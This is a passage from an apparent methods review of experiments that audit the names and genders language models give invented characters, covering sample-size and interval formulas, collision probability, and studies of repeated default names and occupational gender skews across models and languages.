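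The two designs can be combined. To study portrayal, a researcher can put different names into the same prompt and compare what happens to the characters, which amounts to a name-swap audit of fiction.

### Designing a generation audit

A generation audit can randomise details of the prompt, though not the name, which the model produces. The character might be a surgeon or a nurse, live in Ohio or Mumbai, and lead the team or assist. Shieh and colleagues, for instance, varied which of two characters had more power. Using every combination of these details equally often keeps their effects separate. If all the surgeons were in Ohio and all the nurses in Mumbai, a difference in names could come from either the job or the place.

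Vohra and Ravikiran ran into this problem in one of their checks. Rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the comparison between Black and White names, with a raw difference of 0.32. But the two groups of names had appeared on different applications, and when the researchers compared names on similar applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Anyone who analyses part of a large set of stories needs to check that the part is still balanced.

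Each combination also needs several wordings. Rewording made no real difference to ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran's test, but a request for a number leaves a model much less freedom than a request for a story. Chen and colleagues used only one wording, which asked for "the full name of the main character". A prompt that did not mention a name might produce different characters.

Every story should come from a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off. Chen and colleagues ran 75 separate sessions for each occupation on each model. If a researcher asks for ten surgeons in one conversation, the first nine names are in the model's context when it generates the tenth. It may avoid repeating them, which would make the ten surgeons look more varied than the surgeons ten separate users would get.

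The exact model version matters too. In tests of OpenAI's models by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

Both of the 2026 hiring studies set the temperature to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible, but this setting does not suit a generation audit. It could produce nearly the same story hundreds of times, and the researcher would learn only which name is most likely. Chen and colleagues kept the default settings because most people use them. Researchers should report the settings they use, any system prompt, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

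Researchers should also decide how to analyse the stories before they see them. Kline and colleagues registered their analysis plan, and Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance. Researchers are probably more tempted to adjust the analysis when names are invented, because so many choices are reasonable, including which register to use, whether to count fractionally and how to handle Elara. Even with no real differences, 36 comparisons would produce about two "significant" results on average at the usual 5% level. A plan should specify the main comparison, the counting rule and the number of stories.

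Testing whether the method can detect a known bias is also useful. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their rankings and recovered 0.48 where they had planted 0.50, though the smallest planted disparities were hard to distinguish from zero. Researchers auditing generated stories could similarly add stories with a known mix of characters and check that those characters are counted correctly.

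### How many stories are enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a model's surgeons are women. If the true share is p and the researcher wants a 95% margin of error of m, the number of stories needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a share near 50% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 stories. Halving the margin takes four times as many stories, so a margin of 10 points requires only 97, while a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400. Comparing two prompts takes more stories. A researcher needs roughly 390 from each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% women.

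If 7 of 30 surgeons are women, the observed share is 23%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 41%. This uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when counts are small:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of stories and z is 1.96. A result of 7 in 30 is good evidence that fewer than half of the surgeons this model writes for this prompt are women, but the true share could plausibly be as low as one in eight or as high as two in five.

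These calculations account only for the randomness of repeated draws from one prompt. A thousand stories from "Write a story about a surgeon" can give a precise figure for that prompt, but they don't show how much the figure would change with another wording. Treating them as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about stories in general makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Correspondence audits have the same problem, because applications to one job share an employer. Kline and colleagues therefore grouped applications by job when they calculated their margins of error, and Gao and colleagues grouped theirs by posting. In a generation audit, the stories should be grouped by prompt. If the share of women varies between prompts with a standard deviation of s, and the researcher draws the same number of stories from each of k prompts, the standard error of the average is

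√[s²/k + (p(1 − p) − s²)/n]

where n is now the total number of stories. More stories shrink the second term, but only more prompts shrink the first. The table shows three ways to spend 1,000 stories, assuming an average share of 50% and an invented value of 15 points for s.

| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Margin if prompts are ignored | Margin for prompts in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points | ±30 points |
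| 20 | 50 | ±3 points | ±7 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

With one prompt, the researcher could not calculate the last column, because estimating s requires at least two prompts, and preferably many more. Chen and colleagues collected 7,950 stories from each model. The margin of error for any one occupation is about 11 points when the share is near 50%, and the average across all 106 occupations is much more precise. But every story came from the same sentence with a different job title, so we cannot tell from the data how much the results depend on that sentence. Using more wordings helps only if they resemble what people ask for, and 100 small variations on one researcher's sentence may differ much less than the requests of 100 users.

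## Experiments on how few names the models use

The simplest way to test a model's range of names is to ask for a name and nothing else. In *AI Names*, Voss describes noticing that Claude kept suggesting "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" for characters and, surprisingly often, the surname Voss. To check this, Voss sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short request 100 times for each of nine characters, asking only for the name of, for example, a spaceship pilot in a novel.

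Of the 100 pilots, 31 were named Kira Voss, 19 Kira Vance and 10 Kira Vex. In total, 66 had the first name Kira and 40 had the surname Voss. All 100 software developers were named Marcus Chen. All 100 women living in York were named Eleanor, half of them Eleanor Hartley, and 99 of the 100 men living there were named Thomas.

Other roles gave more variety. The plumbers had 46 different full names, led by Mario Castellano with 17, and "the protagonist" had 55, led by Mara Chen with 11. Some of the varied names were similar, though. The travelling wizards had 49 different names, but 52 of the wizards were called Aldric, and many of the surnames were variations on "travelling", such as Wayfarer, Wandermere and Wanderstaff.

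In a test like this, the name comes at the start of the answer, so no opening paragraph can steer the model towards a different one, as it could in a story. The test clearly shows how strongly the model favours a name, but it doesn't measure how often that name would appear in a story.

With an open model, a researcher can read the probabilities of names directly instead of running the same prompt many times. *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* (2024) gave several models the start of a dark fantasy novel that broke off at "The cultist, named". In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Large, the ten most likely names together had 77% of the probability. Most of the base models were much less concentrated and gave their top choice at most 4%, though the base version of Qwen 2.5 gave one choice 28%. These are probabilities for the next token, which may be only the first letters of a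 name, so the probability of a full name could be lower than these figures.

### Names that come in pairs

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used many different prompts instead of repeating one. They wrote 30 prompts that asked for one fictional expert, 30 that asked for two and 30 that asked for three. The one-expert prompts included requests for a short biography of a marine biologist and for the lead author of an invented paper. They ran the prompts on versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini at temperature 1.

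Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the single-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and Aris Thorne in 93% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strongest default found in the GPT models was Elara Voss, at 23%. Read had already written about that name in 2025, as a mysterious figure on large platforms and in model output. With 30 answers, the 95% intervals are wide, about 49% to 81% for Vasquez and 79% to 98% for Thorne. Because the 30 requests all differed, these results, unlike Voss's, don't depend on one sentence, but they do depend on the subject, since nearly all the prompts were about scientists and other scholars.

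Some names also tended to appear together. When the prompt asked for two experts, 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers contained both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and 37% of Gemini's contained both Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. Elara Voss was not regularly paired with any other name. Claude Opus 4 often added a third scientist, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, to Vasquez and Chen. This trio appeared in 20% of its answers to the three-expert prompts, while Sonnet 4 never produced it.

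Brzozowski and Chung describe these pairings as far more frequent than chance, but the evidence for Sonnet 4 is weak. Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of its two-expert answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so if the names were independent, they would appear together in about 18%, not far below the 23% observed. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions, where the pair appeared in 26 of 270 answers and the same calculation, summed over the versions, gives an expected total of about 13. Part of the excess could come from the prompts, because some invite full names more than others.

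There is better evidence that the name a model chooses depends on the character's place in the cast. Sonnet 4 never used the name Marcus Chen in answers about a single expert, but used it in 30% of its answers about two. A researcher who asked only for single characters would have missed one of this model's most common names.

### How the defaults changed between versions

Brzozowski and Chung tested the Claude versions in order of release, which gives a rare view of a default name over time.

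| Claude version | One expert: Elena Vasquez | Two experts: Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

The couple almost disappeared. The results for Elena Vasquez alone are less clear. In the Sonnet models, the fall from 66% to 6% is far too large to be sampling noise. In the Opus models, the figures are 30%, 16%, 30%, 23% and 10%, and with 30 answers each, much of that variation could be noise.

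Brzozowski and Chung conclude from the falling percentages that Anthropic actively suppressed these names when it released new versions. Anthropic might well have tried to fix the repetition if it had noticed it, but new training data could have the same effect without anyone intending it. The default names had also changed before. Elena Rodriguez, an earlier default, still appeared in 16% of Opus 4's single-expert answers but in none from the six versions after Opus 4.1.

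A decline in one name also doesn't show that the names overall became more varied. Sonnet 4.5 gave Elena Vasquez in only 6% of its single-expert answers and Marcus Chen in none, but when Voss asked it for a software developer, it gave Marcus Chen 100 times out of 100. The published results by version track only a few names, so they don't show how often other names replaced them.

### Names in whole stories

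Names repeat even in stories, where the model has more chances to vary what it writes. Elias appeared in 26.5% of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias appeared in only 50 of 272,600 stories that people posted to a writing forum on Reddit.

The four models differed sharply, which the pooled percentages don't show. Per million words, Elias appeared about 10,750 times in stories by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, around 900 times in those by GPT-5.4 Mini and OLMo, and 9 times in those by Claude Haiku 4.5. Almost all uses of Mara came from GPT, and most uses of Elara came from OLMo. Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between models in how many stories contain at least one of 11 recurrent words, but that list also includes professions and the word "lighthouse". The 26.5% for Elias comes from a pool with equal numbers of stories from the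 four models, so someone who used only one of them would see the name far more often or hardly at all.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used any of the three names, but its stories were still repetitive, with 56% titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise found that, across ten models, machine-written stories resembled one another more than human stories did.

Hamilton and Mimno used small, cheap models and very short prompts, though they report that larger models from the same families and more complex prompts gave similar results. In an informal test described in 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May asked Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini for a story and also often got similar ones, about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

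### The chance that two characters share a name

Models overuse different names, so counting how often Elias appears is a poor way to compare them. A model could score well just by using Mara instead. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore use the *collision probability*, the chance that two generated characters drawn at random share a name. They call this the Slop Ratio, and it requires no list of overused names.

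Suppose a set of stories has N named characters, and c_i of them have name i. The chance that the first character drawn has that name is c_i / N. If so, c_i − 1 of the remaining N − 1 characters also have it, so the chance that both do is

(c_i / N) × (c_i − 1) / (N − 1)

Adding this up over all the names gives

SR = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / N(N − 1)

The ten invented surgeons in the starting set above were four Helens, three Davids, two Priyas and one Kenji. The numerator is 12 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 20 and the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the collision probability is 22%, the same as the share of pairs that match (10 out of 45). The measure is 0 when every name is different and 1 when all the characters share one name.

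The inverse of the collision probability is easier to picture. If k names are equally common in a large cast, the collision probability is about 1/k, so a result of 10% means as much repetition as ten equally common names would produce, however many names are actually on the list.

The formula gives very different results for different roles when applied to Voss's counts. The results also depend on whether two characters must share a full name or only a first name.

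| Character requested | Most common answer | Same full name | Same first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | 100% | 100% |
| Woman living in York | Eleanor Hartley (50) | 29% | 100% |
| Spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | 14% | 46% |
| Plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | 5% | 28% |
| The protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | 3% | 19% |

Two protagonists chosen at random share a first name almost one time in five, although their full names look varied. The most common first name is Elena, which 40 of the 100 protagonists have, with 18 different surnames. The most common full name is Mara Chen. The same output can therefore look repetitive or diverse depending on whether a study reports first names or full names.

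### The baseline in 20 models

Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked 20 models for stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects in a fixed order, given either as pictures or as a list of words. Each model wrote about 200 stories with no special instructions about names. The researchers left Llama 3.3 70B out of the averages because it used proper names in only 12% of its stories.

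For the other 19, the mean collision probability was 7.3%, which is what about 14 equally common names would give. Each model used 75 different names on average, but most were rare. On average, a model gave its most common name to 20.9% of its characters and its top five names to 45.5%. When asked to avoid clichéd names, the models still gave the top name to 22.8% of characters. In 4.3% of the ordinary stories with at least two named characters, two characters shared a first name.

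Collision probabilities varied widely around the mean. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 18.8%, equivalent to about five names. The median was 4.4%, or about 23 names. The lowest was 1.4%, or about 70 names, for Qwen 3.5 9B when it received the objects as pictures. When the same model received a list of words instead, its collision probability was 13.5%, or about seven names.

An ordinary user would probably see more repetition than the 7.3% suggests, for two reasons. The figure pools four languages, and any two of them typically share only about nine of their 50 most common names, so pooling them dilutes the repetition that someone writing in English would see. The five objects may also make the stories less alike. In a separate test without them, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312 on a scale where 1 means identical, though this measures the whole text rather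 than the names.

The most common names in the generated stories are far more common than any name in real populations. In the English stories, 18.0% of the characters were called Elara, while the most popular name in the US birth register for 2008, Jacob, accounted for 0.7% of births. None of the five most common names in the English stories was among that register's 100 most popular. French was the only language in which the same name, Leo, was the most common in both the stories and the birth register. It accounted for 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of French births in 2020.

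On average, only 52.2% of the characters in the English stories had a first name that appears in the US register, which covers births from 1880 to 2008. The share was 75.7% in French and 42.7% in German, but the three figures can't be compared directly because the registers differ in coverage. The German one, for example, lists only babies born in Berlin in 2023.

### What a few names do to a demographic count

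When the top name accounts for 21% of characters, replacing it with a name from another group moves both groups' shares by 21 points. A single name would have little effect on the share of women or of any ethnic group if thousands were in use. If a new version of Gemini named characters Elara wherever the old one named them Elias, the share of women would jump. A researcher comparing the two versions might conclude that Google had changed how the model handles gender, even though the jump could come from a change in one common name.

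The collision probability gives a rough idea of the scale of this effect. Imagine that each name a model uses has a probability p of belonging to some group, independently of the others and of how common the name is. The group's share of characters will then vary, depending on which names happened to become favourites, with a standard deviation of about

√[p(1 − p) × SR]

For women, with p at 50%, the average figure of 7.3% gives a standard deviation of about 14 points. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite it is about 22 points, while for a model with 1,000 equally common names it would be less than 2. These aren't forecasts, because a model's most common names aren't chosen at random, but they show that when a model uses so few names, a result of 60% women is weak evidence of a general tendency to write about women. Collecting more stories doesn't help, because they mostly contain the same names. The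 60% would still correctly describe the characters that users get.

Removing the most common name and counting again shows whether a gender majority depends on that name. At least 86 of Voss's 100 protagonists have names that are usually women's. Without the 40 Elenas, at least 46 of the other 60 (77%) do, so the majority doesn't depend on one name. The majority of men's names among the software developers does, because all 100 are named Marcus Chen.

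When models reuse a few names, mistakes in classifying those names also matter more. In a varied cast, misclassifying one name affects only a few characters, and mistakes in opposite directions may partly cancel out. In Hamilton and Mimno's collection, the classification of Elias alone affects more than a quarter of the stories. The name is popular with parents in Berlin and also exists in Spanish and French, so the ethnicity assigned to the lighthouse keepers with that name depends heavily on which name register the researcher uses.

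A model that uses few names can still seem to write varied casts if those names come from different groups. Marcus Chen, Elena Vasquez and Amara Okafor have Chinese, Spanish and Nigerian surnames, and two of the three are women. If a model uses these same three names in each of 100 stories, a count by ethnicity finds three groups, each with a third of the characters, even though the 300 characters share only three names.

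In Voss's results, for example, 139 of the 900 names Claude gave have the surname Chen, including those of all the software developers, 20 of the protagonists' husbands and 19 of the protagonists. No other surname in the 900 is recognisably East Asian. A count of ethnicity would show that about 15% of the characters have an East Asian surname, a larger share than in many real populations, but not that they all have the same one. Calculating the collision probability separately within each group would show the repetition, since the probability for surnames among these 139 characters is 100%.

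## Experiments on the gender of invented characters

Language models released in 2024 and early 2025 usually made the main character of a workplace story a woman. Chen and colleagues found this with all ten models in a test of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of a model's main characters. Lawyers, for example, were mostly women. In 35 occupations at least 80% of the characters were women, while men reached 80% in only five.

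Chen and colleagues compared the share of men in each occupation in the models' stories with two sets of figures. One was the share of men in the US workforce, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other came from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues converted these ratings to percentages, so a rating of 4 became 50% male. On average, the ratings were about five percentage points more male than the workforce, and every model's stories had a smaller share of men than either.

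### The level and the order of the shares

A model can write more women without changing which jobs it treats as more female. Chen and colleagues therefore used two measures. The *average deviation* describes the level. It takes the share of men in the model's stories for each occupation, subtracts the share in the comparison figures, and averages the results over all N occupations:

average deviation = (1/N) Σ (model share − comparison share)

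*Kendall's tau* describes the order. It takes every possible pair of occupations and checks whether both lists put the same one higher:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The figures below are invented and give the share of men in four occupations.

| Occupation | Workforce | Model A | Model B |
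|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Surgeon | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| Teacher | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Nurse | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Average deviation | | −20 points | 0 points |
| Tau | | 1 | 0.33 |

Women make up a far larger share of Model A's characters than of the workforce, but its electricians are still the most male group and its nurses the least. Model B's overall share of men matches the workforce, but it puts two of the six pairs of occupations in the wrong order by share of men.

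The ten real models resembled Model A, though less neatly. Their average deviations from the workforce ranged from −14 points for Gemma 2 2B to −29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Tau was between 0.34 and 0.66 when Chen and colleagues compared the stories with the workforce, and between 0.46 and 0.74 when they compared them with the ratings. For every model, the order was closer to the ratings than to the workforce.

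The difference was often small. GPT-4o had the smallest gap of the ten models, with a tau of 0.567 for the ratings and 0.538 for the workforce. If there are no ties, it ranked about 78% of pairs of the 106 occupations in the same order as the ratings, and about 77% in the same order as the workforce. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, with about 73% and 67%.

Part of this gap may come from the data. For instance, the labour statistics combine writers and authors in one category, while the ratings treat them separately. If a model makes authors female more often than writers, only the ratings can match that difference. Chen and colleagues tested whether each tau differed from zero, but not whether the two taus differed from each other. There is good evidence that the models ranked jobs from male to female in a familiar order, but weaker evidence that they took this order from stereotypes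 rather than from the workforce.

### Later tests of workers

Seven of the ten models came from Google, so they are not ten independent examples, and newer models have since replaced all ten. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They asked for short narratives about people in 15 occupations and compared the results with 2025 labour statistics. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, this model also made a larger share of the characters women than the share of women in the actual workforce.

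The order of the occupations also stayed the same. The odds of a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. If half of the artists were women, about 88% of the nurses and fewer than 1% of the carpenters would be women. Describing the person as a university graduate roughly doubled the odds of a woman.

Gadhia and colleagues chose the 15 occupations partly based on early tests of the model, which could exaggerate the lean towards women, but they saw the same lean in nearly all of the 84 occupations they considered. They used another language model to identify the characters' gender, and it was correct for 90.5% of the narratives whose prompts stated the gender. The study is a useful replication, but it tested only one small model, which is much weaker than current commercial ones.

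van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked for profiles instead of stories. Their prompt named one of 41 US occupations and required a fixed list of details, including name, age and gender. They collected more than 1.5 million profiles from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium.

The models rarely mixed men and women within an occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% the same gender, and Gemini gave 89%. The more common gender in the profiles was usually the majority in the real workforce too, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it was the minority. In 20 of those 27, most of the profiles were of women. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of US chefs. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20%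 in the workforce.

Meanwhile, truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more male than in reality. An average across occupations can hide this. For example, if a model made all the electricians in the table above men and everyone else women, its electricians would be more male than real electricians, but its average deviation would be −26 points.

The estimated overall shift in these profiles depends on how it is calculated. A simple average over occupations shows modestly too many women. The researchers also fitted a curve to estimate the shift for a typical occupation, and found too many women for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek (by 7 to 11 points) but too few for Gemini (by 8). When they pooled the four models, the estimate was 6 points too few, even though three of the four had shown too many individually. It is much clearer that the models gave nearly all the characters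 within each occupation the same gender.

GPT-3.5, an older model, showed almost no overall lean towards either gender in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), which reports 188 men and 172 women in 360 workplace stories. The 95% interval for the share of men runs from about 47% to 57%, so an even split is quite possible, although the paper's summary describes a modest skew towards men. The total also depends on the choice of jobs, since 90% of the nurses were women but only half of the maths teachers were. Naming a country in the prompt may have had an effect. All ten civil engineers in India were men, compared with four out of ten in Germany, but this was the largest difference the researchers found and rests on only 20 stories.

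Gender and occupation are also correlated when the model chooses both. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which covers 12 models, the invented women cluster in creative work, healthcare, marketing and human resources.

### Talking animals

The lean towards women disappears when the characters are animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models an unfinished story in which an animal says, for example, "I must go to the river" and then arrives there. They used seven animals, four destinations and several sampling temperatures, and collected 23,800 endings of up to three sentences. They used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. The last column below excludes animals called neither "he" nor "she".

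| Writer | He | She | "It", "they" or no pronoun | "He" as a share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |

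On average, 57.2% of a model's stories used neither "he" nor "she", and nearly all the others used "he". Only 513 of the 23,800 animals were female, and about half of those were cats. Gender varied greatly with the kind of animal but little with temperature. Two-thirds of the dogs were male, while 96% of the birds had no gender.

The human figures come from 1,327 people, mostly readers of the data journalism site *The Pudding*, who completed nearly the same story. In all of their stories the animal went to the river, the destination for which the models wrote the fewest males. In river stories alone, the models used "he" 31.6% of the time and "she" 2.8%, so on average they wrote somewhat fewer male animals than people did and about a fifth as many female ones. The models' share of male animals was only nine points lower in river stories than overall, so the destination probably doesn't explain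 the whole 25-point gap between GPT-5.1 and the human writers.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, but their experiment did not test this. They found that avoiding gender can leave a cast with hardly any female characters, because the animals that still get a gender are nearly all male.

### Personality tests and people without jobs

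Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models sets of answers to a personality questionnaire of 24 yes-or-no questions and asked them to invent a person who might have given each set. The prompt required a gender but did not suggest one. The researchers used 826 sets of answers and repeated the whole process ten times.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
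| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The models received the same answers, so the differences must come from the models. It is less clear which result is most reasonable. GPT-4o had produced the questionnaire answers in an earlier study by simulating 655 women and 171 men, so a perfect guesser would have made 79% of the people women. But 24 answers about personality are probably poor evidence of gender.

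The questionnaire answers could still change the result greatly. One of the questionnaire's scales, psychoticism, is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give the highest possible score on this scale, GPT-4o made 89% of the people non-binary and Claude 97%. The same change raised the share of men from 78% to 94% in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers know of no studies linking high psychoticism scores to LGBTQ+ identity, and worry that the models are treating a minority identity as a sign of disorder.

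In one small test, leaving out both the job and the personality gave a more even split. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked ChatGPT for 40 stories about "a person" doing something ordinary, such as buying a car or going through college. The person was "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15, and had no pronoun in three. With so few stories, the true share of women could be from about 40% to 69%.

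An even split can also come from the way researchers collect the characters. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) describes ten personas written by GPT-4o that strictly alternated between men and women. Ten independent draws would alternate only about once in 500 attempts, so each choice almost certainly depended on the previous ones.

### How people write the same story

*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) gave people and models the same prompts, which allows a more direct comparison than workforce figures, since those describe real employees rather than invented characters. In June 2019, before crowdworkers could use large language models, 250 Americans continued a story about a human who creates an artificial human. In one version the creator falls in love with the artificial human, and in the other a second human does.

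Of the characters these people wrote, 56% were male, 41% female and 2% non-binary. Beguš found that 68.8% of the artificial humans were female. These female artificial humans made up about two-thirds of all the female characters, so only about 22% of the human characters were women.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 stories from the same prompts in March 2023. The stories contained 76 female characters, 57 male characters and 67 with no stated gender, most of whom GPT-3.5 wrote. GPT-4 made the creator a woman in 21 of its 40 stories, while human writers did so in about 10% of theirs. In these stories at least, the models wrote more female characters than the human writers did, and put women in a role that the human writers usually gave to men.

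The human writers were also 56% male, but Beguš found no general link between a writer's gender and the gender of the characters. In stories by both people and models, the artificial human was female less often when the prompt had someone other than its creator fall in love with it. Human writing is therefore not a fixed baseline either. The plot is also unusual in having a tradition of men creating women that goes back to Ovid's story of Pygmalion.

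### When grammar requires a gender

English often lets a writer leave gender out, but many languages do not. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) gives the example "I am emotional", which in Slovak is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. Other Slavic languages, including Czech and Slovenian, have similar rules, and in several of them even "I cried" reveals the speaker's gender. This makes it very hard to write a first-person story in these languages that leaves the narrator's gender open.

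Gendered job titles in the prompt can also make results hard to interpret. According to *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020), a study of machine translation, Czech mostly has separate forms for men and women in a profession and no grammatical form that covers both. A Czech prompt for a story about a surgeon must normally use one or the other. If the prompt uses the masculine form, a model that writes about a man may simply be following the prompt. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty with Italian job titles.

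*Man Made Language Models?* (2025) explains that French, German and Dutch use masculine nouns for men, but also for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Counting every masculine job title as a man would therefore overcount men. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a German test, keeps a separate category for invented people whose gender is unclear.

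Persian pronouns do not show gender, so Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models for names. They used 96 short descriptions, such as a character who likes green or a friend who studies a particular subject, and ran each about 100 times in Persian and 100 times in English.

In Persian, the models gave mainly men's names for most academic subjects, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never gave a woman's name for engineering and technology or for business and economics. The English prompts produced more women's names, especially from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. In both languages, pink and purple were strongly linked to women, while engineers, plumbers, carpenters, footballers and boxers were almost all men, another exception to the lean towards women.

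Kalhor and Bahrak's summary describes larger gender disparities in Persian, but their own index is higher in English for three of the four models. The index is

(1/N) Σ |2p_i − 1|

where p_i is the share of women's names for item i. It measures distance from an even split in either direction, so 90% women and 10% women both score 0.8. The two results can both be true if the Persian names lean more towards men while the English names are further from an even split, often because they are mostly women's.

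Models may also invent more men than women in languages other than Persian. The main finding of *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) is that models match a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly but lean towards men when they generate media in local languages.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results depend partly on the model. The animal stories and the personality test each gave several models the same input, and the results varied widely between models. But the same model can also favor different genders in different experiments.

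| Model | People at work | Animals | People from personality tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Men 19 points below their workforce share | 40% male, 3% female | 45% men, 26% women |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Men 20 points below their workforce share | Not tested | 100% men |
| OLMo 3 7B | More women than the workforce in all but the most male jobs | 12% male, 3% female | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% men, 48% women | Not tested | 9% men, 91% women |

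Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same contrast. When Voss had it name protagonists, most got women's names, but its male animals outnumbered its female ones by nine to one. The effect of a task also varies between models. Compared with the workplace stories, the personality test produced more men with Llama 3.2 3B and more women with GPT-3.5. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to its results on another.

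Occupation has a large effect on a character's gender, and the workplace studies isolate it well because they change only the job title. Two studies of the same model can still report different gender totals if they use different lists of jobs. A fair comparison would use only the jobs on both lists.

It is uncertain whether animals as such make models choose "he". The animal stories were also much shorter than Chen and colleagues' stories and had no job titles, and the models were not asked for a name. Finkley and colleagues point out that they did not collect matching stories about people. A simple test would be to keep their sentence and replace "the bear" with "the surgeon" or "the woodcutter".

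Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of prompt format, because the prompts also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for a story about a worker and got mostly women, while Amidei and colleagues asked it for a list of personal details based on questionnaire answers and got only men. Either the format or the content of the prompts could explain the difference. Beguš's experiment isolates the effect of wording better, since its two prompts differed only in who falls in love.

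Kalhor and Bahrak come closest to isolating the effect of language, because they translated the same prompts and used the same models. But they asked for Persian names in one case and English names in the other, so the available names changed with the language. Their gender tools were also less reliable in Persian, where they disagreed on 13% of names, compared with 3% in English. Errors of that size could obscure a small difference, but they could hardly explain why Gemini gave no women's names for engineering.

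The totals also depend on how gender is identified and counted. A tool that classifies names as male or female would have missed the 29% of GPT-4o's people who were non-binary. In Beguš's GPT stories, women are 57% of the characters with a stated male or female gender, but 38% of all characters. Women outnumber men in both sets of characters, whichever way gender is counted.

The problem is more serious for the animal stories, where most characters have no stated gender but readers may still imagine one. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) asked 304 Americans about 316 physical descriptions that do not mention gender, such as "a defined jawline". People associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. Asking readers of the "it" stories whether they pictured a male or female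 animal would show whether those characters are as neutral as the pronoun count suggests.

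## Experiments on ethnicity, religion and caste

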